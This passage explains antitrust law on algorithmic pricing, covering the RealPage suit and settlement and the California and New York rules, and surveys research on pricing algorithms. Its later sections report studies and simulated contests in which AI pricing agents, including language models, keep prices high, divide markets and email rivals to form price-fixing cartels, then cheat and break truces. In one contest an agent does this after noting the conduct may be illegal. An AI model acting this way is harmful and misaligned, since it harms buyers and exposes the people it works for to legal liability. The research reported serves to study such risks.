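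**Pooled private data.** Now both firms also send the vendor their order books. A builder asks A for a quote. A can see that B advertises gravel at $12 a tonne, and on its own would have offered $11.80 to avoid losing the sale. But B's order book shows that B has no trucks free that week, so the program recommends $12.50. The builder pays 70 cents a tonne more because the program used B's order book, even though A never sees it.

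If each firm contributes its data on the understanding that the other will too, the firms have at least agreed to exchange information. A court applying the rule of reason would consider what the vendor does with the data. Using the data to estimate how rain affects demand is much less dangerous to competition than using it to tell one firm when the other is too busy to compete. The exchange could also help prove an agreement on price, particularly if each firm expected the other to charge what the program recommended.

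Suppose A promises the vendor that it will charge every recommended price for a year. As with the builder's contracts, it matters whether A's promise depends on B's. If A's promise does not depend on B's, *Gibson* leaves open whether giving the vendor this control restrains trade. If it does, the two firms have fixed prices, even if the program uses only public data and the contract lets each firm override one price in ten.

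## The RealPage case and the new rules for pricing software

The Justice Department accused RealPage, a software company in Richardson, Texas, of doing for landlords roughly what the vendor in the gravel example did when it combined two firms' order books. RealPage is the largest American seller of software that recommends apartment rents. The Department and several States sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. RealPage settled with the Department before trial, so no court in that suit has decided whether the Department's account of the software was right.

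### From signed lease to recommended rent

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement to the court and the public, describes how RealPage's AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar products worked.

Landlords supplied the data through property management software, such as RealPage's OneSite, which they already used to collect rent and track leases. RealPage took data from this software on rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers, tenants' responses to those offers, and projected occupancy. Someone looking for an apartment can see the advertised rent but none of this. A third product, LRO, used figures that landlords typed in, which had sometimes included competitors' private information. RealPage and its clients also phoned or emailed competing buildings for information and called these inquiries market surveys.

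RealPage used the pooled records to train statistical models. One AIRM model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment in a particular building, and two others predicted how likely a current tenant was to renew. When a landlord ran the software, the program applied these predictions to the landlord's building and used competitors' private data again to work out where the building stood in its market. It then recommended a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments) and a price for each unit.

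Suppose landlord A has ten empty apartments and is thinking of cutting its rent. If landlord B's private records show only one vacancy and tenants renewing above the advertised rent, the software can recommend that A hold its rent or raise it.

The landlord could review the recommendation or let the software accept it automatically if it fell within certain limits, such as a maximum increase. With a 3 per cent limit, a $2,000 rent could rise by up to $60 without anyone at the landlord's office deciding to raise it.

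Several features also made the software slower to lower rents than to raise them. It calculated a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' rents, and the Department alleged that its recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. With a floor of $1,800 and a ceiling of $2,200, the software could recommend $2,310 for a building whose own demand justified that rent, but it would recommend $1,800 for a building whose demand justified only $1,710.

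Another rule raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy. The software could also lower its target for new leases. A landlord with 12 empty apartments might have to charge $1,800 to fill them all, but if the target is only ten leases, the software can recommend $1,900 and leave two apartments empty. This is a poor choice for the landlord when competitors are cutting their rents, but a much better one when their software is also limiting leases to keep rents up.

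### Three claims and RealPage's answer

In its first claim, the Department alleged that RealPage and the landlords had violated Section 1 by agreeing to share competitively sensitive information and use it to set rents. It pointed to the data in the software and to user meetings where competing landlords allegedly discussed pricing strategies and market trends.

The Department also claimed that the landlords had agreed to use software designed to align their prices. It relied on each landlord's separate agreement with RealPage, and alleged that both sides knew the purpose of this design and explained it with the phrase "a rising tide rises [sic] all ships". Las Vegas hotel guests made a similar argument in *Gibson* and lost, but they had not alleged that the vendor shared confidential information.

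The last claim, under Section 2, was that RealPage had monopolised or tried to monopolise the market for rent-pricing software. According to the Department, RealPage had collected so much private data through its licences that a competitor could catch up only by making similar agreements with landlords. A vendor selling software without pooled data would have had an inferior product.

RealPage denied wrongdoing. Its lawyers said that the private data had been aggregated and anonymous, and that using it had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Landlords could also refuse any recommendation, as Fortune (2025) noted in its report on the settlement. This freedom is a good defense against the claim that landlords had agreed on rents, but a weaker one if automatic acceptance meant that nobody used it. It does little to answer the claim about sharing data, because landlords can agree to exchange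 information and still set their own prices.

### What RealPage agreed to

The settlement that the U.S. Department of Justice filed on November 24, 2025 distinguishes training, when RealPage builds its models, from runtime, when the software applies them to a particular building. The restrictions on runtime are tighter. The Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars the software from using private data from buildings with other owners when it calculates a rent. The software may use the owner's own records and anything readily accessible to the public, including what a landlord tells a person who plausibly claims to be looking for an apartment. The purpose is to make each landlord set rents without knowing its competitors' actual vacancies and renewals.

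There are two exceptions. If a new building lacks the two years of records the software needs and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same data for competing buildings. RealPage may also keep using market surveys from before September 30, 2024, but it may not conduct new ones.

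The wording seems to leave another gap, because the runtime ban does not cover data about a competitor's building that a landlord enters itself. RealPage may not pass such data to other landlords, but the text does not clearly stop the software from using the data to price that landlord's own apartments. The Department says that recommendations will use only the owner's own data and public data, so it presumably reads the ban more broadly. If landlord A phones landlord B for its occupancy figures, the call could still violate Section 1, however the software uses the answer.

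RealPage may train models on other owners' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from leases still in effect. To simplify checking, the settlement treats any database copy at least 16 months old as free of current leases. An 18-month lease signed in January 2025 would count as expired in May 2026, although it had about two months to run. The Department accepted this because only about 7 per cent of American leases last longer than a year. RealPage may use the old rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer, and may not use them to calculate a market rent.

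The geographic limit is meant to stop the models from learning how landlords in a particular city set rents. The three existing AIRM models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and any new model trained on private data must treat the whole country alike. The Department reasoned that states tend to be larger than the local markets in its complaint. This reasoning fits Texas better than Rhode Island, which lies entirely within the Providence metropolitan area. The settlement also counts the District of Columbia as a state for some purposes, so a "statewide" pattern there might reflect a single city.

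The redesigned features are supposed to remove the bias towards higher rents and return decisions to the landlord. Each landlord must set its own limits for automatically accepting recommendations. RealPage may no longer lower the target number of leases, except to round it. When a floor plan is full, the software must rely on that building's information. RealPage may not penalise a landlord for overriding a recommendation or reward one for accepting it.

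The software must also let a landlord allow recommendations below the price floor by the same percentage as above the ceiling. In the earlier example, if the landlord allows recommendations up to $2,310, 5 per cent over the ceiling, the software must be able to allow them down to $1,710, 5 per cent under the floor. A separate rule requires equal percentage limits on daily increases and decreases.

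RealPage's pricing advisers, the employees who help landlords with their settings, may not pass on competitors' private data. Discussion at user meetings may not cover pricing strategies or market trends drawn from such data, and somebody trained in antitrust law must attend or monitor the meetings. Without these terms, landlords could exchange in conversation the information that the software no longer provides.

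A monitor chosen by the Department and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, or up to four and a half if the Department extends the term. The monitor can interview employees and inspect the code. Without that access, an outsider could not tell whether a recommendation of $2,050 came from public listings or from a neighbour's leases. The order lasts seven years, although the Department can end it after four, so it could run for two years or more without a monitor. If RealPage violates the order, the Department need only prove the violation by a preponderance of the evidence to have the company held in contempt.

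The court has entered the settlement as a final judgment. Dixon (2026) reported on May 19 that the federal judge in North Carolina had approved it (*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage had already promised to follow the terms while the judge considered them.

### The landlords and the States

Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments, settled with the Department in August 2025. The *Final Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina entered on March 2, is stricter as written than RealPage's. Greystar may not use software whose models were trained on another owner's private data, however old the data are. It also may not attend RealPage's user meetings or agree with other landlords to use a particular pricing program.

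Greystar manages buildings for many owners, so two towers on the same street may compete for tenants but have the same manager. The judgment bars the software from combining the towers' private data if they have different owners. Otherwise a large manager could combine competitors' data by itself, as the Department had accused RealPage of doing for a whole market.

But another paragraph lets Greystar use any program that complies with RealPage's settlement, which allows training on other owners' data after 12 months. A competing vendor can qualify by certifying that its product meets either standard. Few vendors would choose the stricter one, so RealPage's terms will probably set the working standard for everyone. (The judgment also says that general spreadsheet software such as Excel is not a pricing product, which should reassure anyone who worried that the hotel cases would outlaw spreadsheets.)

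LivCor, a Chicago landlord, and Willow Bridge, a Dallas property manager, have their own pricing software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) for LivCor, filed that December, bars the company's software from using any private data from outsiders. LivCor may train models of supply and demand on private data from all the buildings it serves, including those with different owners, but only if it leaves out rents, discounts and occupancy.

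The U.S. Department of Justice's July *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge lets the company license its program, RaMi, to other companies if the program meets the same conditions. Under the judgment, information is not private merely because people have to pay for a subscription to see it. That makes sense for a listings service anyone can join, but it would be a loophole if the price or membership rules kept out everyone but landlords, much as grocers could not buy the Agri Stats reports. Cortland settled in January 2025, and the Department has since proposed a judgment against Pinnacle as well.

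The federal settlements all regulate conduct, and the States have also collected money. Greystar agreed to pay nine of them $7 million, according to Courthouse News. That is less than $9 for each apartment it manages nationwide, though many of those are in other states. LivCor agreed to pay the same nine States another $7 million in a settlement the court entered in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Kentucky, which had sued separately, settled with Greystar in July.

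The District of Columbia brought its own case. Two landlords settled for $1.4 million in June and agreed to change their pricing practices (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*). Two more settled for $9.3 million in September (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). In the renters' class action, a Tennessee court approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

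The federal settlement did not end the States' claims against RealPage itself. After the judge approved it, North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV that the State's case was still active. RealPage has argued that the federal terms leave the States with nothing to sue over. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reported that the States asked the judge in September to reject that argument. RealPage has a point about orders that would duplicate the federal one. But seven years of restrictions on its conduct do not compensate anyone for past rents, and a State may reasonably want terms that the Department did not obtain.

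### Are the terms too weak?

Critics noted that RealPage paid nothing to the federal government and admitted no wrongdoing. The company had also already made the platform changes the settlement required, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025). The complaint about money is partly misdirected, because a civil suit of this kind asks a judge to stop the conduct and does not lead to a fine. Compensation was always more likely to come from lawsuits by renters and the States. RealPage could have reversed its voluntary changes at any time, but now it needs the court's permission to do so and must open its code to a monitor.

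The more serious criticism is that the settlement may not stop RealPage from coordinating competitors' prices. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that generally favours stronger enforcement, raised this concern in a commentary by its lawyer David Fisher, which it sent to the Department during the public comment period. Fisher describes RealPage as an "algorithmic cartel manager" that both collected competitors' information and set common pricing rules for them.

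Rent software that uses only data from public listings can still be programmed to recommend that one landlord follow another's increases, like the gravel program that read only public prices. The settlement permits such recommendations, although they make tacit coordination easier.

The settlement does restrict shared rules in one case. When a building has too little history, RealPage may use a made-up curve for how demand changes with rent, but it may not use the same curve for competing owners in the same metropolitan area. The Department says this removes "a meaningful means of pricing alignment". By that reasoning, it is odd that RealPage may still use the same trained models for every landlord in a city. A model trained on many landlords' renewals to predict how large an increase tenants will accept can give all of those landlords the same advice, even if the renewals are more than a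 year old.

In May the government told the court that the settlement fully resolved its concerns (Perlman 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). In its earlier statement, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the terms fit the facts of the apartment industry and avoided the time, expense and uncertainty of a trial. It also stressed that the judge only had to decide whether the settlement was within the public interest, not whether a better one was possible. The judge's approval under that standard is therefore weak evidence that the terms will work.

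The government has the better argument on current private data. Without its competitors' vacancies and signed rents, a landlord loses most of the information it got from the pooled records, and the equal limits on increases and decreases remove an obvious bias. Fisher's objection is stronger on common models. But a landlord does not violate Section 1, at least in the Ninth Circuit, by independently choosing software that uses public prices. The Department therefore might not have won a ban on such software at trial, and a legislature that wants one would have to change the law.

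### California: sharing an algorithm, and forcing its use

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, adds rules on pricing software to the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust statute. It applies to every industry. The law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data to recommend, align, stabilise, set or otherwise influence a price or another commercial term, such as output. The definition covers both public and private data, so a program that only reads competitors' websites can qualify, though one that works solely from its user's own sales does not.

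The first prohibition makes it illegal to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Using one is not illegal by itself. The Cartwright Act already banned such conspiracies, so the prohibition mostly confirms that using software is no defence.

The second prohibition, which is new, applies to anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm and coerces another person to adopt the price it recommends. If a vendor threatens to cancel gravel firm A's licence for rejecting more than one recommendation in ten, a customer suing the vendor would not have to show that A and B had agreed on anything. Under Section 1, the same threat might be only a term in a vertical contract.

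The statute does not define coercion. The threat to cancel is an easy case, but a vendor might instead offer a discount to firms that accept most recommendations, or make a manager fill in a long form to reject one. RealPage's settlement expressly forbids both incentives to accept a price and obstacles to overriding it. A California court could decide that a small discount is persuasion and not coercion, which would make the settlement stricter than the statute on this point.

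AB 325 also changes what a plaintiff must allege in a complaint under the Cartwright Act, whether or not the case involves software. The complaint must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but need not allege facts tending to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. *Twombly* already required only plausibility, so the change looks modest, but it should help plaintiffs most when parallel prices have two believable explanations, because a judge may not dismiss the complaint merely for failing to rule out the innocent one. The plaintiff still has to prove the conspiracy later. A federal judge hearing a Cartwright Act claim may decide that federal pleading rules apply instead.

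A suit filed in June 2026 over Kalibrate's fuel pricing software tests these provisions. Filling stations display their prices on roadside signs, so anyone can collect them. The rule in RealPage's settlement would allow a program that relied on those signs, but under AB 325 the program could still be a common pricing algorithm.

Two hypothetical gas stations face each other across a road and charge $4.60 and $4.70 a gallon. Both use the same program, which reads the signs and advises the cheaper station to charge $4.70. If each owner chose the program independently and is free to ignore it, neither has broken the California law, even if the cheaper station follows the advice and its customers pay 10 cents more. The outcome changes if the vendor assured each owner that the other would follow the advice, and each signed up for that reason. A complaint alleging those assurances should survive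 even if the owners could have matched each other's prices without software, as fuel retailers long did.

A driver without evidence of an agreement could try the coercion rule instead. She would need to show that somebody forced a station to adopt the recommended price, for example by threatening to cut off its software. The higher price alone would not be enough. Although the definition is broad, a claim still requires proof of a conspiracy or coercion.

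### New York's ban, and the argument about speech

New York went further, but only for housing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law in October 2025, and it took effect that December. The law covers software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processing them by computer, and recommending rents or other lease terms. A landlord breaks the law by setting rents based on those recommendations while knowing or recklessly disregarding what the software does. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps landlords coordinate by operating or licensing the software also breaks the law.

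New York treats the use of the software as the agreement. If landlords A and B both give their rents to a program, and A adopts the $2,050 rent it recommends, A can be liable without having promised B anything. A renter who sues therefore does not have to show that each landlord relied on the others, which was the hardest thing to show about the hotels in the Atlantic City case. A landlord who uses the program to fill apartments faster and at lower cost than its competitors may also be breaking the law.

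RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025. It argued that its recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment and that the law would ban them even when they rest on public data. The argument has some support in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs, and treated the records as speech. But price-fixing agreements are also made through speech, and in *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949) the Court held that speech loses its protection when it is an integral part of illegal conduct.

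*Giboney* fits most easily if the landlords have an agreement, because the recommendation then helps them carry it out. It fits less well when the only illegal conduct is following the recommendation. New York would do better to argue that it regulates how landlords set rents, and that a vendor may still publish what it likes about the market. The law is easier to defend when the software pools private leases than when it compares advertised rents. For advertised rents, the State would have to explain why landlords may read one another's listings but may not have a computer do it.

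In 2024, San Francisco passed the first city ban on rent-setting software that uses competitors' nonpublic data. Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Jersey City later passed their own bans. RealPage sued Berkeley, California, in April 2025, arguing that the city's ordinance violated the company's right to free speech. A city can act faster than a legislature, but a landlord with buildings in several cities may need different software settings for each.

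Connecticut adopted a statewide ban in late 2025 on rent software that analyses competitors' nonpublic data. Because the ban covers only nonpublic data, it avoids the most awkward part of New York's position, but it also allows the program that matches public listings. Colorado's legislature had passed a bill on rent-setting software earlier that year, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it, partly because he was concerned that it would also stop uses of data that help fill empty apartments.

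The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a bill in Congress sponsored by Senator Amy Klobuchar, would let courts presume an agreement when competitors in any industry share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm. The firms would then have to show that they had not agreed. Another bill, the End Rent Fixing Act, covers only housing and would ban coordinating rents through a common service, much as New York law does.

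The table compares the rules for a landlord or other seller whose software also serves its competitors.

| | Is an agreement between competitors required? | Which data are barred? | Who can sue or enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 1** | Yes, for price fixing or a data exchange between competitors; separate contracts with a vendor may also be challenged, with mixed success | None automatically; courts weigh exchanges of data under the rule of reason | The Justice Department, States, and injured businesses and individuals |
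| **RealPage settlement** | No; RealPage is liable for breaking any term | Other owners' nonpublic data when the software calculates a rent, with narrow exceptions; for training, data under 12 months old or from current leases | The Justice Department |
| **California (AB 325)** | Yes for the conspiracy rule; no for the coercion rule | None automatically; public and nonpublic competitor data both count towards the definition | The attorney general, district attorneys, and injured businesses and individuals, including indirect buyers |
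| **New York (rents only)** | No separate agreement; knowingly or recklessly following the recommendations is enough | Rents, supply levels and lease dates collected from two or more landlords, if software uses them to recommend lease terms | The attorney general, and probably injured renters under the state's general antitrust statute |

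## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

The hotels and landlords in the software cases used the same vendors as their competitors, so customers could look for an agreement in the firms' dealings with those vendors. Suppose instead that the two gravel firms buy different programs from unrelated vendors. Each program tracks its owner's sales and the prices on both firms' websites, and is instructed only to earn as much as possible over time. If the price of gravel then settles at a high level, the owners may never have communicated, and neither may know why its program charges what it does.

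Programs have done this repeatedly in simulated markets. The evidence from real markets is much thinner.

### Faster reactions

In the gravel example, the firms can sustain the high price without an agreement only if each puts a weight of at least two-thirds on next month's profit. At a weight of 0.6, firm A would undercut, because holding the high price is worth $250,000 to it and undercutting is worth $270,000.

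Now suppose both firms have programs that change prices every day, so B responds after one day instead of a month. A is as impatient as before, and its weight of 0.6 on profits 30 days away equals a daily weight of about 0.98 (the thirtieth root of 0.6). The threshold is still two-thirds, because every profit in the table is divided by 30. A's daily weight is above that threshold, so A now does better to hold. Undercutting earns it about $2,700 extra on the first day and costs it about $1,300 on every later day.

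At A's level of patience, undercutting is unprofitable even if B's program takes up to 23 days to respond. But the calculation assumes that customers also buy day by day. If one low quote can win A a builder's orders for a whole season, B loses that work even if its program matches the price the next morning.

A single firm that changes prices faster than its rivals may be enough to raise prices across a market. According to Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Brown and MacKay found in 2023 that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. A slower firm gains little from a price cut if its rival's program matches the cut before many customers switch.

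### A program that learned to retaliate

Speed makes a high price easier to sustain, but a program still has to find it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs could find a high price by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program continually corrects a table of estimated long-run profits.

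Two simulated firms with identical costs sold similar products. Each firm's program could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the price a monopolist owning both firms would charge. The competitive level here is the price at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. The program stored only the two prices from the previous period. Each pair of prices is called a state, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 states. For every state, the table had an entry for each of the 15 prices the program could charge next, or 3,375 entries.

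After each period the program corrected the entry it had just used:

new entry = (1 − *α*) × old entry + *α* × (profit this period + *d* × best entry in the new state)

Here *d* is the discount factor and *α*, the learning rate, sets how much one experience counts. Suppose A's program uses this rule with *α* at 0.15 and *d* at 0.95, and both gravel firms charged the high price last month. In thousands of dollars, its entry for holding that price is 2,000, which is the value of earning 100 a month for ever. Its entry for undercutting is 2,100, an overestimate left over from earlier experiments. The program therefore undercuts and earns 180. But B's program is about to respond with a low price of its own, and the best entry in the new state is only 1,200. The entry for undercutting becomes

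0.85 × 2,100 + 0.15 × (180 + 0.95 × 1,200) = 1,983

The next time both prices are high, A's program will keep its price high because 2,000 is now the larger number, even though nobody gave it any information about price wars.

A program that always picked the largest entry would never test the others, so Calvano and his co-authors had the programs choose at random at first, then less and less often. In the version they studied most closely, the chance of a random choice was still 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million.

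The economists measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the programs captured. In the gravel example, where profits run from 60 to 100, capturing 85 per cent of the gap would mean earning 94. The programs captured 85 per cent on average in that version, and between 70 and 90 per cent across the other learning rates and amounts of experimentation that the economists tried. The average fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

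High prices could mean that the programs had learned badly and were missing a chance to undercut. To check, the economists forced one of two trained programs to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both had returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. The program forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the forced cut was small, both programs then set even lower prices, which looks more like punishment than a drift back to normal. When the economists removed the programs' memory, so that they could not retaliate, profits fell almost to the competitive level.

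The same behaviour sustains the high price in the gravel formula, but the programs raised their prices again after a cut, which the firms in the formula never do.

The main practical objection was that the programs learned too slowly. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. They began earning more than the competitive profit well before then, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But Calvano and colleagues found that such training carries over poorly to new partners. When they paired trained programs with new ones, the share of the gap fell from 85 per cent to about 20, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

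Other economists asked whether the result depends on the kind of program. Asker and co-authors found that prices can end up competitive if a program also works out what it would have earned at the prices it did not charge. Some critics suspected that the programs had just experimented too little, but Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

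Both sides may be right about their own programs. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard learning methods, not including Q-learning, in a market where the seller with the lower price wins every sale. One method often kept prices high. Of the 21 pairings without it, 20 ended at competitive prices after ten million periods. Learning programs therefore do not always lead to high prices, even when competing firms both use them.

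### Language models with one instruction

A language model is already trained on a vast amount of text, so it can set prices from the first day. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano's team had built and had them set prices for 300 periods. Each agent received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a program.

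The economists compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first set also included a reminder of that priority and a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", while the second included a note that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

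Some of the agents' notes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, the economists returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Its price rose on average by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. These effects are small, and fewer than 300 of some 88,000 sentences in the original notes mentioned price wars, so avoiding price wars is probably only part of why the agents kept prices high.

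GPT-4 is now an old model, but in the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for the much more capable GPT-5.2. In a September replication, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found a weaker effect using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same two instructions. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the profit wording, but in only 29 per cent with the wording about selling more.

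In all these runs the two sellers used the same model and had the same goal, which makes it easier for each to anticipate the other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the sellers, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told some agents to maximise profit over a long period and others to consider only the near future. In another test they gave the two agents unequal access to competitors' past prices.

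| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 22 per cent |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10 per cent |
| **Unequal access to price data** | 7 per cent |
| **One patient agent, one Q-learning program** | 2 to 8 per cent |
| **A larger and a smaller model, both patient** | 21 per cent |
| **Three patient agents** | 36 per cent |
| **Four patient agents** | 11 per cent |
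| **Five patient agents** | 3 per cent |

Most of these results fit the gravel formula, in which impatience and slow detection both make undercutting more attractive. The result for three sellers is harder to explain. Adding a third seller slowed coordination, as expected, but prices still ended higher than with two sellers and fell only when a fourth joined.

An October 2026 study by Lee suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the number of sellers. Lee placed four sellers in each market and ran them on the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning set to the minimum. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Sellers using Gemini captured 72 per cent, and those using DeepSeek captured 24 per cent. Sellers using GPT captured none, because their prices rose so high that customers stopped buying.

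Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest price, tended to be more collusive than markets in which the same models competed only against copies of themselves. Yet Gemini earned less in mixed markets than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, so swift punishment can't have been the main reason prices stayed high in those markets. The pattern resembles an old one among human sellers, in which one firm holds a high price and the others profit by pricing below it.

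The way a firm sets up its model also affects whether prices stay high. In the October study by Bichler and colleagues, agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high. Other agents received only a summary of the market and their own profits, and every 25 periods they chose a range of prices from which a computer drew at random. When two of these agents faced each other, their prices moved towards the competitive level.

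Language models have also divided markets without being told to. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and co-authors, two firms run by GPT models each sold the same two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. The firms chose how much to produce, and each withdrew from the product that its rival made more cheaply. Competition can also lead firms to specialise in this way, but buyers are harmed when the costlier producer leaves entirely and the remaining firm can raise its price without competition. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and classed half of 90 runs as severe collusion.

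### Agents that email each other

In the experiments described so far, the agents could communicate only through prices or quantities. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a simulated business contest in which agents can also write to each other. Each agent manages its own vending machine, all at the same location, for a simulated year and tries to finish with the most money.

In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the contest and that the price of bottled water had risen to $3. The model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Its successor, Opus 4.8, still joined price cartels but less often, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In the company's other business simulations, the later Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

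*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a contest that summer in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street and emailed each other under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol then charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). By giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin, it became the cheapest machine on the street, and every cartel has to deal with this incentive to cheat.

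In a vending test, Claude Opus 5 noted at one point that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. It also broke 11 truces across all the runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

These simulations had few runs, and a model told to win a contest may treat it as a game, so they are weak evidence of how often a company's pricing agent would email a competitor's. But they do show that an agent can propose a price floor, get it accepted and recognize that this may be illegal, without a person suggesting it. If a human sales manager had sent Sol's email, prosecutors would have little need for economic evidence to prove an agreement.

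### Petrol stations in Germany

In 2024, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu published the best-known field study, on German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software around 2017. They did not know which stations had the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station changing its prices more often or responding to competitors faster.

According to Lee's summary, margins in areas with just two competing stations rose when both had adopted software but not when only one had. In a 2020 working-paper version, the increase was 28 per cent where both had adopted and averaged 9 per cent across all adopting stations. These percentages refer to the margin, not the pump price. For a station earning 8 cents a litre over its costs, a 28 per cent increase in margin would add a little over 2 cents to the price of a litre.

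The economists found no rise in margins at stations with no competitor nearby, though software that merely predicted demand better should have raised margins there too. They also found that margins started to climb only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. I find this fairly persuasive evidence that the software weakened competition, but weaker evidence that the programs *taught themselves* to do so, because the economists could not inspect the software. Two stations with the same vendor might have received the same advice, or a manager might have changed the settings after watching the competitor for a year.

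Fish and colleagues cite a more general study of other industries, by Adams and co-authors, in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Those firms may also have been growing more profitable for other reasons.

The laboratory results may not apply to real markets. The simulated sellers usually had steady costs and demand, and could see every price. If a real gravel firm cuts its price because diesel has become cheaper, its competitor's program has to either retaliate or treat the cut as a sign that its own costs will soon fall too. High prices are also harder to sustain when competitors come and go. When Calvano's team let one firm enter and leave at random, the programs' share of the gap fell below 60 per cent, and many price cuts became profitable.

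The simulations may also understate the problem. Most used cheap or older models and did not allow communication. In actual markets, managers can watch what a program does and keep the settings that earn the most.

### Who could have agreed?

Section 1 requires an agreement between at least two parties, which is hard to find if the owners of the gravel firms chose their programs independently and never communicated. A program that matches price cuts is following its own owner's policy, one that a human manager could lawfully follow. The result is tacit coordination, the conduct that Turner and Posner argued about in the 1960s. Calvano and colleagues likewise write that their programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action".

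Using the same language model does not create an agreement either, although it could give competitors a way to collude. In his May 2026 speech, Glad noted that most AI providers train their models on what users enter, unless the user opts out. He said the model could become the hub of a conspiracy if competitors enter confidential prices knowing that the model will use them to advise the others. A plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement between the competitors themselves, known as the rim.

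The owner of a pricing program can come closer to an agreement with a competitor by telling it how the program works. Suppose A announces on its website that its program will follow any price increase by B within an hour and match any cut. B can then raise its price with almost no risk. A court might treat the announcement as an ordinary price guarantee or as an invitation to B to raise its price, depending largely on whether it was meant for customers or for B. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients not to disclose anything about their pricing algorithms, partly because a regulator could treat the disclosure as communication with competitors.

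The analysis changes if the programs exchange messages. Suppose A's program emails B's program to propose a minimum of $12 a tonne, B's program accepts, and both companies charge $12. A program is not a "person" under the Sherman Act, so it cannot itself violate the Act, but a company can act through it. Nearly every State has a statute under which two companies' programs can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. It would be odd if a company could enforce a contract its program made with a customer but disown an agreement the same program made with a competitor.

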